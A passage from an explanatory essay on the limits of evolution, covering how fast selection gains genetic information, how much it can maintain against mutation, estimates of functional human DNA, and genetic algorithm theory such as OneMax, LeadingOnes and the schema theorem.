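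A sexual population can also do worse than an asexual one in the long run. Nowak, Neidhart and colleagues (2014), in *Multidimensional Epistasis and the Transitory Advantage of Sex*, simulated evolution on rugged fitness landscapes. On these landscapes, a species can reach a local peak, where every small change lowers fitness even though higher peaks exist elsewhere. Recombination helped early on by combining useful mutations. Later, the advantage reversed because the recombining populations became trapped at local peaks much more readily than the asexual ones.

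MacKay expected evolution to favour genomes whose parts interact only weakly, because species with such genomes adapt faster. He also suggested that errors in making proteins could smooth out a rugged fitness landscape. If a cell makes 1,000 slightly different copies of a protein and one happens to work, a gene close to a good design already gives its owner an advantage. He offers this conjecture mainly for early life.

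Two of Worden's other objections misread the model. He argues that it has only about G levels of fitness, so either the genome holds very little information or vast numbers of different organisms must be equally fit by coincidence. But different organisms can be equally fit without coincidence, just as many different sets of correct answers earn the same mark in an examination. If some positions mattered slightly more than others, the ties would disappear and the rate would barely change.

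He also says that with a million positions, a population gaining 1,000 bits per generation could evolve his 40-bit sense organ in a single generation. But in the model, those bits are spread over the whole genome. Any particular 40 positions would take about 2,500 generations to become uniformly good, longer than the 1,300 generations in Worden's example. The species gains information so quickly because the other 999,960 positions are improving at the same time.

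### Ranking, linkage and the supply of new alleles

MacKay's population breeds strictly by fitness rank, and every couple has exactly four young, however bad conditions are. MacKay argues that other forms of selection give similar results. If pairs of individuals compete at random and the fitter one breeds, the population evolves only √2 times more slowly. Chance deaths slow evolution more. If genes account for a tenth of the variation in rank, the gain per generation falls to about a third of MacKay's figure, though it would still grow with the square root of G.

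With a sharp cut-off, a harmful allele also does more damage in a genome that already has many of them. One more makes no difference to an animal far above the line, but it can be fatal to one just above it. This pattern is called negative epistasis. Peck, Waxman and Welch (2012), in *Hidden Epistastic Interactions Can Favour the Evolution of Sex and Recombination*, report that laboratory studies have not generally found it to be ubiquitous. They also show that it can favour sex while being almost impossible to detect with current methods, so the laboratory results don't establish how closely natural selection resembles truncation.

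In MacKay's basic model every position assorts independently, but in real genomes positions close together on a chromosome are usually inherited together. This linkage means a harmful allele can spread because it sits beside a useful one. MacKay also simulated genomes of 1,000 positions with an average of about 50 crossovers each. Large populations evolved almost as fast as in the basic model, but a population had to be larger to avoid getting stuck with harmful alleles, especially when crossovers could happen only at fixed places.

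Fifty crossovers per thousand positions is far more mixing than human genomes undergo. A human egg or sperm has a few dozen crossovers across some 3 billion base pairs, so two positions 10,000 bases apart separate only about once in 10,000 generations. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay suggested that the rate should depend on the square root of the number of linked groups. By that rule, if chromosomes passed down whole, a species with 100 of them would gain information only about ten times as fast as an asexual one. Crossovers fall in different places over the generations, so the true figure for a sexual species should be higher, but well below the square root of the number of bases.

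MacKay's rate also depends on a stock of useful variation that runs out. He allowed 400,000 generations since human ancestors split from other apes, and estimated that gaining √G bits per generation over that time would total 40 million bits for a G of 10,000, or 4 billion for a G of 100 million. But his model cannot accumulate more than G bits. With 100 million positions, the population would have the good allele at every position after about 25,000 generations, having gained 100 million bits. Both of his totals exceed G, so they could only describe turnover, with new information replacing old as the environment changed which alleles were good.

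After that, further progress needs new mutations, and Worden objects that bad alleles vastly outnumber good ones, so a species may wait many generations for a good one. Yudkowsky's later summary of the debate, *Speed Limit and Complexity Bound For Evolution (post summary)*, restates the fast result with this in mind. With random mating and perfect selection, the rate grows with the square root of the number of beneficial mutations entering the population. Yudkowsky had remarked that nobody sees species gaining thousands of bits per generation, and Wei Dai answered that beneficial mutations may be too rare. If so, sex removes the one-bit limit, but the long-run rate in a real species depends much more on its supply of beneficial mutations than on the length of its genome.

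## How much information a genome can hold against mutation

A species also has to keep the information it has already gained. Each generation brings new copying errors, and selection has to remove the harmful ones about as fast as they arrive. A genome with more meaningful positions gets more harmful errors, so selection may be unable to keep up beyond some size, called the complexity bound.

### One mutation, one death

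The oldest argument for such a bound comes from a paper Haldane published in 1937. Suppose that mutation damages a certain gene in a share u of newborns, and that the damage adds s to the risk of dying young. The damaged gene becomes more common until deaths remove it as fast as mutation supplies it. If a share q of the population carries it, that happens when q × s = u. But q × s is also the share of the population that the damage kills in each generation, so that share equals the mutation rate, however severe the damage. Biologists call this "one mutation, one death". A mutation that is always fatal kills its first carrier, while one that kills 1 in 10,000 carriers spreads to about 10,000 individuals before it causes a death.

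The summary on LessWrong uses short-sightedness to illustrate a gloomy consequence of the rule. If glasses make it less dangerous, more people become short-sighted, until the total harm returns to its original level.

It also means that a species loses the same share of its young to each position where mutations do harm, whether the harm is large or small. *Mutation load under additive fitness effects* calculates the total loss for humans. If each person is born with U new harmful mutations on average, and these act independently, only a share e^(−U) of the young survive. One estimate of U is 2.2, which means that 11 per cent survive and each woman would need about 18 children to keep the population steady. Women have never averaged close to that many, so either the estimate is wrong or the rule doesn't describe humans.

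In 1971 the chemist Manfred Eigen found a related limit while studying the origin of life. The first self-copying molecules must have copied themselves inaccurately, and he wanted to know how much information they could have kept. Take a sequence of G units with a chance m of error at each. A copy is perfect with probability (1 − m)^G, which is close to e^(−mG). If the best sequence multiplies k times as fast as its rivals, it can hold its share of the population only while k × e^(−mG) is at least 1. The longest sequence that selection can keep is therefore:

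G = ln k / m

Beyond this error threshold, the best sequence dwindles and the population becomes a mix of damaged copies. With k = 2, the limit is 69 units at one error per hundred units, and 69 million units at one error per hundred million, which is roughly the mammalian rate.

In *Adaptation and Natural Selection* (1966), the biologist George Williams argued from limits of this kind that most lineages had reached their limit long ago. He saw no reason to think that mammals are more complex than dinosaurs were. On this view, a species at the limit can still evolve, but only by replacing old information with new. Kimura's figure of 100 million bits gained since the Cambrian would then leave out the losses.

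### The 25-megabyte estimate

In *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, Yudkowsky estimated how much information selection can maintain in a mammal's genome. He assumed one bit of selection per generation and one copying error per hundred million bases. By the one-death rule, every meaningful base takes the same amount of selection to maintain, and he took one bit to be enough to offset about one harmful error per genome. A genome with 100 million meaningful bases gets one such error per generation, so selection can maintain at most 100 million. At 2 bits per base, that is 200 million bits, or 25 megabytes. Nearly all the rest of the human genome would have to be junk, meaning DNA whose sequence makes no difference to fitness.

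Aaronson had objected to an earlier reading of this argument, but when he reread the post he found the argument much stronger than he had thought. He illustrated it with a string of n bits that should all be 0. At each step, someone may repair one bit of their choice, and then two randomly chosen bits flip. If a share p of the bits is wrong, the two flips add 2(1 − 2p) wrong bits on average, because a flip that hits a wrong bit corrects it. The repair removes one wrong bit, so repairs and flips balance when p is one quarter. In the long run, three quarters of the string is correct, however long it is.

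With 100 random flips per step instead of two, the same calculation leaves 50.5 per cent of the bits correct, hardly better than chance. With fewer than one flip per step, the repairs keep up and the whole string stays correct. If each bit flips with probability m, a string of n bits has an average of mn flips per step, so the longest string that one repair per step can keep intact has 1/m bits. For an error rate of one in 100 million, that is 100 million bits, which was Yudkowsky's figure.

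Aaronson suggested that a genome could in principle protect any amount of information by using an error-correcting code, which adds redundant bits so that errors can be detected and undone. He doubted that evolution had produced anything of the kind beyond local DNA repair, since changing a single base can cause a serious disease. A code that was too good would also block useful mutations. Another reader suggested a cruder form of redundancy, in which a genome carries four copies of an essential gene. An organism would then die only when all four had failed, and its death would remove four mutations at once. Yudkowsky replied that four copies also suffer mutations four times as often as one.

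Neither Aaronson's string nor Yudkowsky's calculation allows for more than about one repair per generation. This turned out to be the weak point.

### What the simulations kept

Yudkowsky wrote a short program to check his result. It simulated a population with random mating, a mutation rate of 0.1 per bit, and half the young dying in each generation. He expected the population to keep 10 correct bits, but it kept 20, and he wasn't sure why.

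Wei Dai rewrote the program to run faster and tried it with 1,000 individuals, 1,000 bits each and no beneficial mutations. He varied the mutation rate m from 0.03 to 0.14. The number of bits kept was proportional to 1/m², rather than to 1/m as Yudkowsky's argument implied. Runs of 5,000 generations gave about the same result as runs of 300. With 100 individuals, the population kept about a third fewer bits, still in proportion to 1/m². At a mutation rate of 0.005, where the limit would be 200 bits by Yudkowsky's argument, a population of 1,000 kept 947 of the 1,000 bits.

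A later commenter changed the simulation so that the organisms reproduced asexually in some runs and mated assortatively in others, meaning that they paired with partners of similar fitness.

| Reproduction | Mutation rate per bit | Bits expected (1/m) | Bits kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asexual | 0.1 | 10 | 6 |
| Asexual | 0.05 | 20 | 12–13 |
| Asexual | 0.025 | 40 | 27 |
| Sexual, random mating | 0.1 | 10 | 20 |
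| Sexual, random mating (Wei Dai) | 0.005 | 200 | 947 of 1,000 |
| Sexual, assortative mating | 0.1 | 10 | 25–26 |
| Sexual, assortative mating | 0.05 | 20 | 66 |

The asexual runs fit the error threshold well. With two offspring per parent, Eigen's condition gives limits of 6.6, 13.5 and 27.4 bits at these three mutation rates. So Yudkowsky's reasoning was roughly right for asexual organisms. The assortative runs are harder to interpret, because halving the mutation rate raised the number of bits about 2.6 times, which is more than the old argument predicts but less than the fourfold rise that an inverse square would give.

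### How one death removes many mutations

The one-death rule gives the number of deaths an average mutation causes when mutations act independently. Yudkowsky in effect also assumed that each death removes only one mutation. But when individuals compete, those with the most mutations tend to lose, and each loser takes all of its mutations out of the population.

Sex matters because it keeps the number of harmful mutations varying between individuals. Suppose two parents each have one harmful mutation, at different places in the genome. Of four offspring, on average one inherits neither mutation, two inherit one, and one inherits both. If the one with both dies, a single death removes two mutations. An asexual parent with one mutation passes it to all its offspring, and once the last undamaged genome is lost, the lineage can recover one only if a new mutation happens to reverse the damage.

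The inverse square follows from the same square-root effect that speeds up the gain of information in MacKay's model. If genomes carry N harmful mutations on average, and recombination deals them out at random, the number in any one genome typically differs from N by about √N. Removing the worse half of the population therefore lowers the average by something like √N, or 0.62√N with MacKay's constant. Mutation meanwhile adds about mG new ones to a genome of G positions. The two balance when:

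mG ≈ 0.62√N, or N ≈ 2.6 × (mG)²

The genome stays mostly intact if N is small compared with G. This requires G to be well below 0.4/m², so halving the mutation rate lets selection maintain a genome four times as long. In Wei Dai's run at a mutation rate of 0.005, he found 947 correct bits out of 1,000. A version of this balance that allows for the bits already lost predicts 940.

If all 3 billion bases in the human genome mattered, each copy would pick up about 30 harmful mutations per generation. The one-death rule would then require each parent to have e^30 offspring, about ten trillion. In the model, two offspring per parent would be enough, and each genome would carry about 2,300 harmful mutations at any time, fewer than one per million bases. Wei Dai concluded that this line of argument gave no reason to believe most human DNA is junk.

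That conclusion depends on the model's assumptions that every position assorts independently, that deaths strictly follow fitness rank and that no mutation is fatal by itself. Removing a mutation that always kills its carrier still takes one death, with or without sex, because the carrier dies before it can compete. Linkage and accidental deaths would also lower the ceiling. The simulations show that the 25-megabyte limit doesn't follow from its premises, but they don't provide a better number for mammals.

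Yudkowsky withdrew the 25-megabyte figure and asked readers to cite only Williams's arguments and the findings of the Human Genome Project. He kept the wider claims that evolution has some speed limit and some complexity bound, and that about one bit per generation fits the observed pace of evolution. He also thought that the human genome's small number of protein-coding genes, about 25,000, suggested that not all of its 3 billion bases could be meaningful. The LessWrong summary adds that the failure of an argument for an upper limit doesn't show that the genome holds more than that limit.

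The gene count is weak evidence, though. One reader pointed out that the body uses the protein collagen in skin, tendons and ligaments, and needs other DNA to control when and where it makes collagen.

### How much human DNA is functional

Aaronson noted that a single species with more than 25 megabytes of functional DNA would refute Yudkowsky's estimate. Whether humans are such a species depends on what counts as functional. ENCODE, a large project that mapped biochemical activity across the human genome, counted any stretch with such activity as functional, which came to 80 per cent of the genome. An argument about mutation needs a narrower definition, under which a position is functional only if changing it can do harm.

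In *8.2% of the Human Genome Is Constrained*, Rands, Meader and colleagues (2014) compared the genomes of pairs of mammals to find long stretches where neither species had gained or lost any bases. There are more of these stretches than chance would produce, because selection removes insertions and deletions that disrupt functional DNA. From the excess, they estimated that 7.1 to 9.2 per cent of the human genome is functional, or 220 to 286 million bases. At 2 bits per base, that is 55 to 72 megabytes.

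A more recent estimate from different evidence is similar. Di, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The landscape of fitness effects of putatively functional noncoding mutations in humans*, used the frequencies of variants among living people, since selection keeps harmful variants rare. They estimate that mutations are harmful in about 7 to 9 per cent of the DNA that doesn't code for proteins, and that about four fifths of these mutations lower fitness by less than 0.1 per cent. They also cite a comparison of 240 mammals, which found that mutations are harmful in up to 10.7 per cent of the whole genome.

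Humans seem to have two or three times as much functional DNA as Yudkowsky's limit allowed, but the excess matters less because many changes to functional DNA are harmless. If 40 per cent are harmful, a figure that the biologist Dan Graur has defended, 220 to 286 million functional bases get as many harmful mutations as 88 to 114 million bases where every change is harmful, which is almost exactly Yudkowsky's 100 million. But he counted the errors in one copy of the genome, and each person has two. That makes about two new harmful mutations per person, close to the estimate that would require 18 children per woman. The one-death rule therefore fails for humans even if 92 per cent of the genome is junk.

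Biologists have used the rule much as Yudkowsky did. *The Case for Junk DNA* explains that if a species can tolerate only about one harmful mutation per generation, and people have 70 to 150 new mutations of all kinds, at most about 1 per cent of the genome can be essential. Later models, in which a species can tolerate several slightly harmful mutations, raise this to 10 per cent. In 2017 Graur recalculated the limit from the number of children people can have. According to Kever, in *New Limits to Functional Portion of Human Genome Reported*, he put the upper limit at 25 per cent and the probable figure at 10 to 15 per cent.

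Warren Ewens had earlier faulted Haldane's speed limit for comparing the average individual with an ideal one that didn't exist. Galeota-Sprung, Sniegowski and Ewens (2020), in *Mutational Load and the Functional Fraction of the Human Genome*, make the same objection to Graur, who uses a person with no harmful mutations as his standard of comparison. They also found that he had counted twice as many functional positions as he should have. Even if only 5 per cent of the genome is functional, the chance that a given person has no harmful mutations is about e^(−320), so they worked out how fit the fittest person in a population of a billion would be, taking average fitness as 1.

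| Share of genome that is functional | Fittest of a billion, 0.1% harm per mutation | Fittest of a billion, 1% harm per mutation | Person with no harmful mutations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.15 | 1.56 | 4.95 |
| 10% | 1.22 | 1.88 | 24 |
| 25% | 1.37 | 2.72 | 3,000 |
| 100% | 1.88 | 7.39 | 79 trillion |

The harm in the table is for someone who inherits the mutation from both parents. A fitness of 1.88 means the fittest person would need to have 1.88 times the average number of children, which is easy. The required number becomes hard to reach only if most of the genome is functional and mutations are fairly harmful. Galeota-Sprung and colleagues conclude that mutation does not force the functional share of the genome to be low. They take no position on what the share is, but think it may well be small.

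Matheson, Hernández and colleagues (2025), in *Human deleterious mutation rate slows adaptation and implies high fitness variance*, think these figures understate the problem. They put the average harm of a new mutation at 0.9 per cent for someone who inherits a single copy, nearly twice the highest value in the table, and the number of new harmful mutations at 2 to 10 per person. Their simulations are more realistic than Wei Dai's. They model 20,000 individuals with 23 pairs of chromosomes and about two crossovers per chromosome. Fitter individuals are more likely to breed, but there is no sharp cut-off.

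These populations also survive, although their genomes don't stay intact. In one run of 200,000 generations, 56,255 harmful mutations reached fixation, each with a tiny effect. So did 6,387 beneficial ones, which were about a hundred times as strong on average and made up for the damage. In a real cell, many proteins might each come to fold slightly worse, until a better chaperone, a protein that helps others fold, compensates for all of them at once. This can't happen in Aaronson's string, where the only way to make up for a wrong bit is to flip it back.

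The repairs still use up selection that could have gone towards new adaptations. Matheson and colleagues find that a population adapts to a changing environment about 13 per cent more slowly with 2 new harmful mutations per person than with none, and about 55 per cent more slowly with 10. At worst, repairs on this scale would roughly halve the rate of useful gain, a much milder effect than a genome filled to capacity would have.

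Williams's claim that genomes filled up long ago is harder to test. Rands and colleagues estimate that half of the human genome's functional noncoding DNA turns over within about 130 million years, compared with over a billion years for protein-coding DNA. Only 2.2 per cent of the human genome has stayed functional in both humans and mice since the two lines split. This turnover resembles the exchange of old information for new that Williams described, but the calculation assumes that the total amount of functional DNA stays constant, so it can't show whether mammals have reached a ceiling.

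## What genetic algorithm theory says about the rate

A genetic algorithm is a computer search method modelled on evolution, which the computer scientist John Holland set out in a 1975 book. Its population consists of candidate solutions to a problem, usually strings of 0s and 1s. In each cycle, the program scores every string with a fitness function and chooses strings to breed, favouring those with high scores. It crosses them in pairs, so that each new string takes some of its bits from one parent and the rest from the other. It also flips a few bits at random, as mutations. The new strings then replace the old ones for the next cycle.

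MacKay's model of a sexual population is essentially a genetic algorithm, so theorems about genetic algorithms are directly relevant to the speed limit. But computer scientists usually measure an algorithm's speed in fitness evaluations, the number of candidates it has to score, because scoring takes most of the computing time. The speed limit is per generation, and one generation can test a thousand animals or a billion at the same time, so a method can be fast by one measure and slow by the other.

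### How many bits a round of selection supplies

In a comment under *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, Phil Goetz argued that culling half a population supplies far more than one bit of information. If someone splits a population into two groups at random and asks God which group is fitter on average, the answer gives one bit. If God instead sorts the population into a fitter half and a less fit half, the sorting gives much more, and this is closer to what selection does.

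Goetz started from a full ranking of n organisms, which takes about n log₂ n bits. Keeping the fitter half reveals nothing about the order within either half, so he subtracted the bits needed to rank each half separately:

n log₂ n − n log₂(n/2) = n bits

If n organisms compete in pairs and the winner of each pair breeds, selection supplies one bit per contest, or n/2 bits in total.

Wei Dai counted the possible sets of survivors. There are six ways to choose two survivors from four animals, so specifying which two survived takes about 2.6 bits. Specifying 500 survivors out of 1,000 takes about 995 bits. Goetz's formula approximates the same number. Wei Dai concluded that a sexual species could gain up to about √G or N bits per generation, whichever is smaller.

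Goetz later acknowledged, in the discussion of *Information theory and FOOM*, that if n bits are spread over n genomes, each genome gets only one bit, although he did not think this meant that the species as a whole had gained only one. Wei Dai came to agree with Yudkowsky that the count was not really relevant, because most of those bits never reach the next generation's allele frequencies.

The problem is easy to see with a small genome. Suppose 1,000 animals have 20 positions each, and each position has a right and a wrong allele, so there are about a million possible targets, or combinations of right alleles. Apart from ties, the target and the existing genomes determine which 500 animals survive. The choice of survivors can therefore convey at most 20 bits about the target, even though it takes about 995 bits to specify which 500 survived. Recombination then mixes the survivors' genes,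 so two quite different sets of survivors with the same allele frequencies will have much the same offspring.

Some programs don't keep a population. *Genetic Algorithms and Explicit Search Statistics* treats the population as an implicit store of statistics about the search and replaces it with an explicit list of probabilities, one for each position. The program uses these probabilities to generate new candidates, then adjusts the probabilities towards the candidates that score well. On many standard test problems, simpler methods like this did better than genetic algorithms.

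Goetz described his count as "Eliezer-approved", but Yudkowsky did not fully endorse it. Yudkowsky thought the real problem was whether conditions in nature are more like Worden's model or MacKay's, and added that "mathematical assumptions are cheaper than empirical truths". The count shows that a round of selection is not inherently limited to one bit, but it does not provide an estimate of the rate.

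### One bit per comparison

A single comparison between two candidates gives at most one bit of information, because it has only two outcomes. A program that learns about fitness only through comparisons therefore needs at least G of them to find a hidden string of G bits. Teytaud and Gelly (2006) proved limits for algorithms of this type in *General lower bounds for evolutionary algorithms*. These limits do not restrict a generation to one bit, because a generation can include any number of comparisons.

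The standard test problem is OneMax, in which the program has to match a hidden bit string and a candidate's score is the number of positions it has right. MacKay uses the same fitness function. With 10,000 positions, a score can take 10,001 values, so one evaluation supplies at most 13.3 of the 10,000 bits needed, and no method can reliably succeed in fewer than about 750 evaluations.

Practical methods need many more evaluations. A simple hill climber keeps one string, flips a random position and accepts the change unless the score falls. If it starts with half of 10,000 positions right, it needs about 91,000 evaluations to get them all right, and most of those test flips of positions that were already correct.

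Lehre and Witt (2010), in *Black-Box Search by Unbiased Variation*, found the general limits too low to be very informative about the methods people use. They considered algorithms that treat all positions alike and favour neither 0 nor 1. If such an algorithm uses only mutation, the number of evaluations it needs grows at least in proportion to G log G on any problem with a single best string. The hill climber's evaluations on OneMax grow at this rate, so no other mutation-only method of this type can do much better there.

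Larger broods don't help mutation much either. Lehre and Sudholt (2019), in *Parallel Black-Box Complexity with Tail Bounds*, extended the analysis to algorithms that test λ candidates at once. On OneMax, the number of generations must be at least proportional to G/ln λ, so going from a thousand candidates per generation to a million at most roughly doubles the speed. The original argument gets the same logarithm by counting survivors, so its general form has a rigorous proof for evolution by mutation alone.

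As in MacKay's model, mutation is less useful once a population has high fitness. Milton and Kennedy found that it usually helps only when targeted at individuals with few correct alleles.

Recombination avoids the logarithm, but only with a large population. In MacKay's model, a population that starts with half of 10,000 positions right takes about 252 generations to get them all right. The table compares the computation this takes with the hill climber's, for two population sizes, one from MacKay's rough condition and one from the stricter condition he cites.

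| Method | Generations | Candidates scored |
|---|---|---|
| Hill climber, one string at a time | 91,000 | 91,000 |
| Sexual population of 100 | about 252 | 50,000 |
| Sexual population of 8,500 | about 252 | 4.3 million |

With 8,500 individuals, the sexual population evaluates nearly 50 times as many candidates as the hill climber, but it finishes sooner because it tests 17,000 offspring at once.

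In the population of 100, the average gain is 40 bits per generation from 200 young, or a fifth of a bit for each animal born, so MacKay's rates don't require selection to get an implausible amount of information from each death. In nature, these tests happen in parallel, which makes generations the right unit for evolutionary time, but the number of evaluations matters more for a program with a fixed amount of computation.

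The compact genetic algorithm gets at most one bit of information from each cycle. It keeps one probability for each position, draws two candidates, compares their scores and moves the probabilities slightly towards the winner wherever the two differ. The single bit from that comparison changes thousands of probabilities, much as Bob's single bit changed all of Alice's examination answers. With good settings, the number of cycles needed to solve OneMax again grows roughly as G log G. *Improved Runtime Analysis of a Multi-Valued Compact Genetic Algorithm on Two Generalized* (2025) analyses versions with more than two possible values at each position, as in DNA, which has four. It removes a logarithmic factor from an earlier estimate of the running time and gives the first bound for a harder variant of OneMax.

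### Holland's implicit parallelism

Holland thought that a genetic algorithm gets more information from each evaluation than it appears to. His argument concerns schemas, patterns that fix some positions in a string and leave the others open. The schema 11**, for example, matches every four-bit string that starts with two 1s.

Suppose the population is 1101, 1110, 0100 and 0010, and fitness is the number of 1s. The scores are 3, 3, 1 and 1, with an average of 2. Two strings match the schema 11**, and both score 3. If strings breed in proportion to their scores, the expected number of copies of the schema rises to 2 × 3/2 = 3. Crossover cuts a string at a random one of the three gaps between positions, and only a cut in the first gap can separate the two 1s. If half the strings undergo crossover, it breaks at most a sixth of the copies on average, which leaves at least 2.5. Mutation reduces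 this slightly.

The schema theorem generalises this calculation:

expected copies next generation ≥ copies now × (average fitness of the schema ÷ average fitness of the population) × (chance that crossover and mutation leave it intact)

Short schemas with above-average fitness therefore tend to spread. Each four-bit string matches 16 schemas, because each position can be fixed or open. Together, the four strings above match 48 of the 81 possible schemas. Selection changes the frequencies of these schemas using only four scores, which Holland called implicit parallelism. He expected crossover to combine short, fit schemas, known as building blocks, into longer and fitter ones.

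But the 48 schemas' average fitnesses all come from the same four scores, so together they contain no more information than those scores. If many strings share both a good schema and a bad one, the scores can't separate their effects. The theorem also covers only one generation and gives a lower bound, so it can hold for an algorithm that searches badly.

*The Royal Road for Genetic Algorithms* (Mitchell, Forrest and Holland, 1992) proposed test problems with the features that were supposed to suit genetic algorithms. In one of these "Royal Road" functions, a string has 64 positions in eight blocks of eight. A block of all 1s earns 8 points, and an incomplete block earns nothing. Inside a block, the problem is like the combination lock without clicks, but each finished block is an obvious building block for crossover.

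The results in *When Will a Genetic Algorithm Outperform Hill Climbing?* went against the expectations of Mitchell, Holland and Forrest. Over 200 runs, the genetic algorithm needed an average of 61,334 evaluations to find the best string. A hill climber that flipped random positions and accepted any change that didn't lower the score needed an average of 6,179. Two other hill climbers never found the best string within 256,000 evaluations, because they looked for changes that raised the score, and in an unfinished block there usually aren't any. The successful one could move between equally good strings until it completed a block by chance.

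The genetic algorithm was slow partly because of hitchhiking. When one string completed a block, its descendants quickly took over the population, carrying whatever 0s it had elsewhere. The population then contained many near-copies of the same string, so testing them all revealed little about the other blocks. Biologists find the same linkage problem when a harmful allele spreads beside a useful one.

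Mitchell and colleagues also worked out how fast a genetic algorithm could be without hitchhiking. Their idealised version draws a new random string each time and instantly copies any missing blocks from it into a saved string. On the 64-position problem it would need about 700 evaluations, because each new string tests all eight blocks at once. The hill climber, which changes one block at a time, needs about 6,500 in theory. The idealised algorithm has an unfair advantage because it is told in advance which blocks matter.

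They then tried a 128-position problem that gave much smaller rewards for progress, so that no string took over too quickly. With a population of 500, the genetic algorithm reached the second and third levels much faster than the hill climber, and reached the third about twice as often. Neither reached the fourth within a million evaluations. Crossover could help, but only with a careful balance between selection and diversity.

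### Where the advantage is real

Baum, Boneh and Garrett (2001), in *Where Genetic Algorithms excel*, found a problem on which a type of genetic algorithm beat every competitor they knew of when the scores were noisy. In this Additive Search Problem, a close relative of the game Mastermind, each position contributes to the score independently. Their algorithm, Culling, keeps the best candidates and builds each new one by copying each position from a randomly chosen survivor. It was efficient and tolerated a great deal of noise.

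Standard genetic algorithms did much worse than hill climbing on the same problem, even though the schema theorem holds for it. Baum and colleagues also tested whether genetic algorithms would achieve implicit parallelism on a version of the problem with many more schemas. The genetic algorithms did not, but an algorithm designed to explicitly test many schemas succeeded.

Tolerance of noise matters for biology because accidental deaths are noise in an animal's fitness score. Friedrich, Kötzing and colleagues later proved that the compact genetic algorithm remains efficient even under extreme noise, a result cited in *Runtime Analysis of the Compact Genetic Algorithm on the LeadingOnes Benchmark* (2025). A mutation-only algorithm with a conventional population can't handle such noise efficiently, however large the population. A single hill climber may throw away a good change after one unlucky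 score, whereas an allele spread across a large population gets tested in many bodies.

*The Fundamental Learning Problem that Genetic Algorithms with Uniform Crossover Solve Efficiently* (2013) defends a revised form of implicit parallelism. It applies a genetic algorithm to finding the few relevant attributes among a large number n when some of the answers the algorithm gets are wrong, and estimates that the computing time grows only slightly faster than n. The argument combines symmetry with a statistical test of simulated runs, so it is not a full mathematical proof. The result is consistent with the limit of one bit per yes-or-no answer, because identifying each relevant attribute among a million takes only about 20 bits.

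### Watkins's comparison of sexual and asexual breeding

The results so far concern how long it takes to find a target. Watkins asked how much information selective breeding can maintain in a single genome despite constant damage from mutation. His main result is therefore a bound on complexity, although his equations also imply a rate.

In his model, the breeder keeps the half of the population that best matches a target string. By Eigen's error threshold, an asexual population that keeps nearly perfect copies of its best genome can hold about 0.7/m bits, where m is the mutation rate per position. Watkins allowed for longer genomes and the strongest possible selection, in which only the fittest individual breeds. The capacity is then of order log N/m, so a larger population adds very little. With sexual reproduction and a very long genome, the capacity is:

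information in one genome ≈ 0.115/m² bits

At a mutation rate m of one in a thousand, that is about 115,000 bits, compared with about 700 in the near-perfect asexual copies. The sexual population needs more than about 250 individuals to come close to 115,000 bits. An asexual population could match that only if its size grew exponentially with 1/m, which is not feasible.

A genome that reaches this capacity has many errors. In a genome of a million positions with the same mutation rate, only about 69 per cent of positions would match the target, so each would carry about a tenth of a bit, or about 100,000 bits in total. Watkins compares such a genome to an error-correcting code.

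The implied rate is also well above one bit per generation. If a large population starts with random genomes of a million positions, Watkins's equations give about 45,000 bits in a single genome after 500 generations, an average of 90 per generation. This figure accounts for damage from mutation.

At the mammalian mutation rate of about one in a hundred million, the formula gives a capacity of about a thousand trillion bits. A genome would need to be vastly longer than any real one to reach that, so in this model mutation sets no practical limit for mammals. But an animal would also need a way to build a reliable body from individually unreliable instructions. Watkins suggested that gene regulation and development might be robust enough, but he didn't know whether such codes can evolve or remain stable. His capacity figure also assumes the most favourable kind of fitness function.

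### Harder fitness functions

OneMax is an easy problem because each correct position raises the score by itself. In Jump, a harder problem, the score rises until only a few positions are wrong, then drops sharply and stays low until every position is correct. Suppose a string of 10,000 positions has two errors, and correcting either one alone would lower its score. Flipping two random positions has about a 1 in 50 million chance of correcting both. But if two parents each have two errors, in different places, a child has a 1 in 16 chance of inheriting the correct value at all four places.

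Jansen and Wegener used a problem of this kind to prove that crossover can make search enormously faster. *Many Objective Problems Where Crossover is Provably Essential* (2024) extends such results to problems with several goals at once. On the problems it constructs, search without crossover takes exponentially long. These proofs show that recombination can be valuable even when genes interact strongly, but they rely on problems designed so that crossover could supply the missing pieces.

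The parents' errors must also be in different places. If the population has become copies of one string, both parents have the same errors and crossover can't correct them. Much of the recent work is therefore about how a population stays diverse. *Parent Selection Mechanisms in Elitist Crossover-Based Algorithms* (2026) examines a related question, which is how to choose the parents to cross.

Crossover loses its advantage in LeadingOnes, where the score is the number of correct positions before the first mistake. In a large random population, about half the strings have the first position right, and these are the higher-scoring half. Selection makes the first position correct throughout the population but has almost no effect on the rest. Crossover then reshuffles the later positions, which are still no better than chance. Selection does the same for the second position in the next generation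 and for the third in the one after that.

A sexual population that keeps its better half therefore gains about one bit per generation on LeadingOnes, however long the genome is. If one in k of the young survives to breed, it gains about log₂ k bits, the amount expected from the survivor count. *Runtime Analysis of the Compact Genetic Algorithm on the LeadingOnes Benchmark* finds that, with the best settings, the number of evaluations needed grows roughly as the square of G. For 10,000 positions, LeadingOnes takes tens of millions of evaluations or more, compared with around a hundred thousand for the hill climber on OneMax.

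OneMax and LeadingOnes can have the same target, and so require the same number of bits, but a sexual species gains those bits at very different rates on the two problems. The OneMax results are a counterexample to a universal limit of one bit per generation, but how far the rate exceeds that limit depends on many alleles being useful at the same time. When each improvement is useful only after the one before it, as in the stages of Worden's sense organ, recombination does little to raise the rate above Worden's limit.

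## A general bound on information gain, proved in 2022

Every rate so far depends on a particular fitness function. Hledík and colleagues proved a limit that holds for any fitness function, with or without sex, and for any form of mutation and recombination. This limit is far looser than one bit per generation. The proof needs a measure of genetic information that works in all these cases, so they built one by comparing evolution with and without selection.

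### Evolution with and without selection

For example, a gene might have a good allele and a bad one in a population of 40, where the good allele raises fitness by 5 per cent. Mutation turns either allele into the other once in 200 births. If the same history were run many times, an individual picked at random at the end of a run would carry the good allele half the time without selection and about 87 per cent of the time with it.

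The Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities lies from another, converts this difference into bits. For each outcome, it takes the logarithm of the probability with selection divided by the probability without. It then averages these logarithms, weighting each by the probability with selection:

0.87 × log₂(0.87/0.5) + 0.13 × log₂(0.13/0.5) ≈ 0.44 bits

The result would be zero if selection made no difference, because both ratios would be 1, and one bit if every run ended with the good allele.

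This is the information at the level of the genotype. Hledík and colleagues also apply the divergence to the whole population, comparing how often each mix of genotypes arises. In the same example, the population-level figure is 0.8 bits. It is higher because selection also makes populations more uniform, which can't be seen in a single individual. In Watkins's prison story, the colleague can read the genotype-level information from one fly and could get the population-level information by catching them all.

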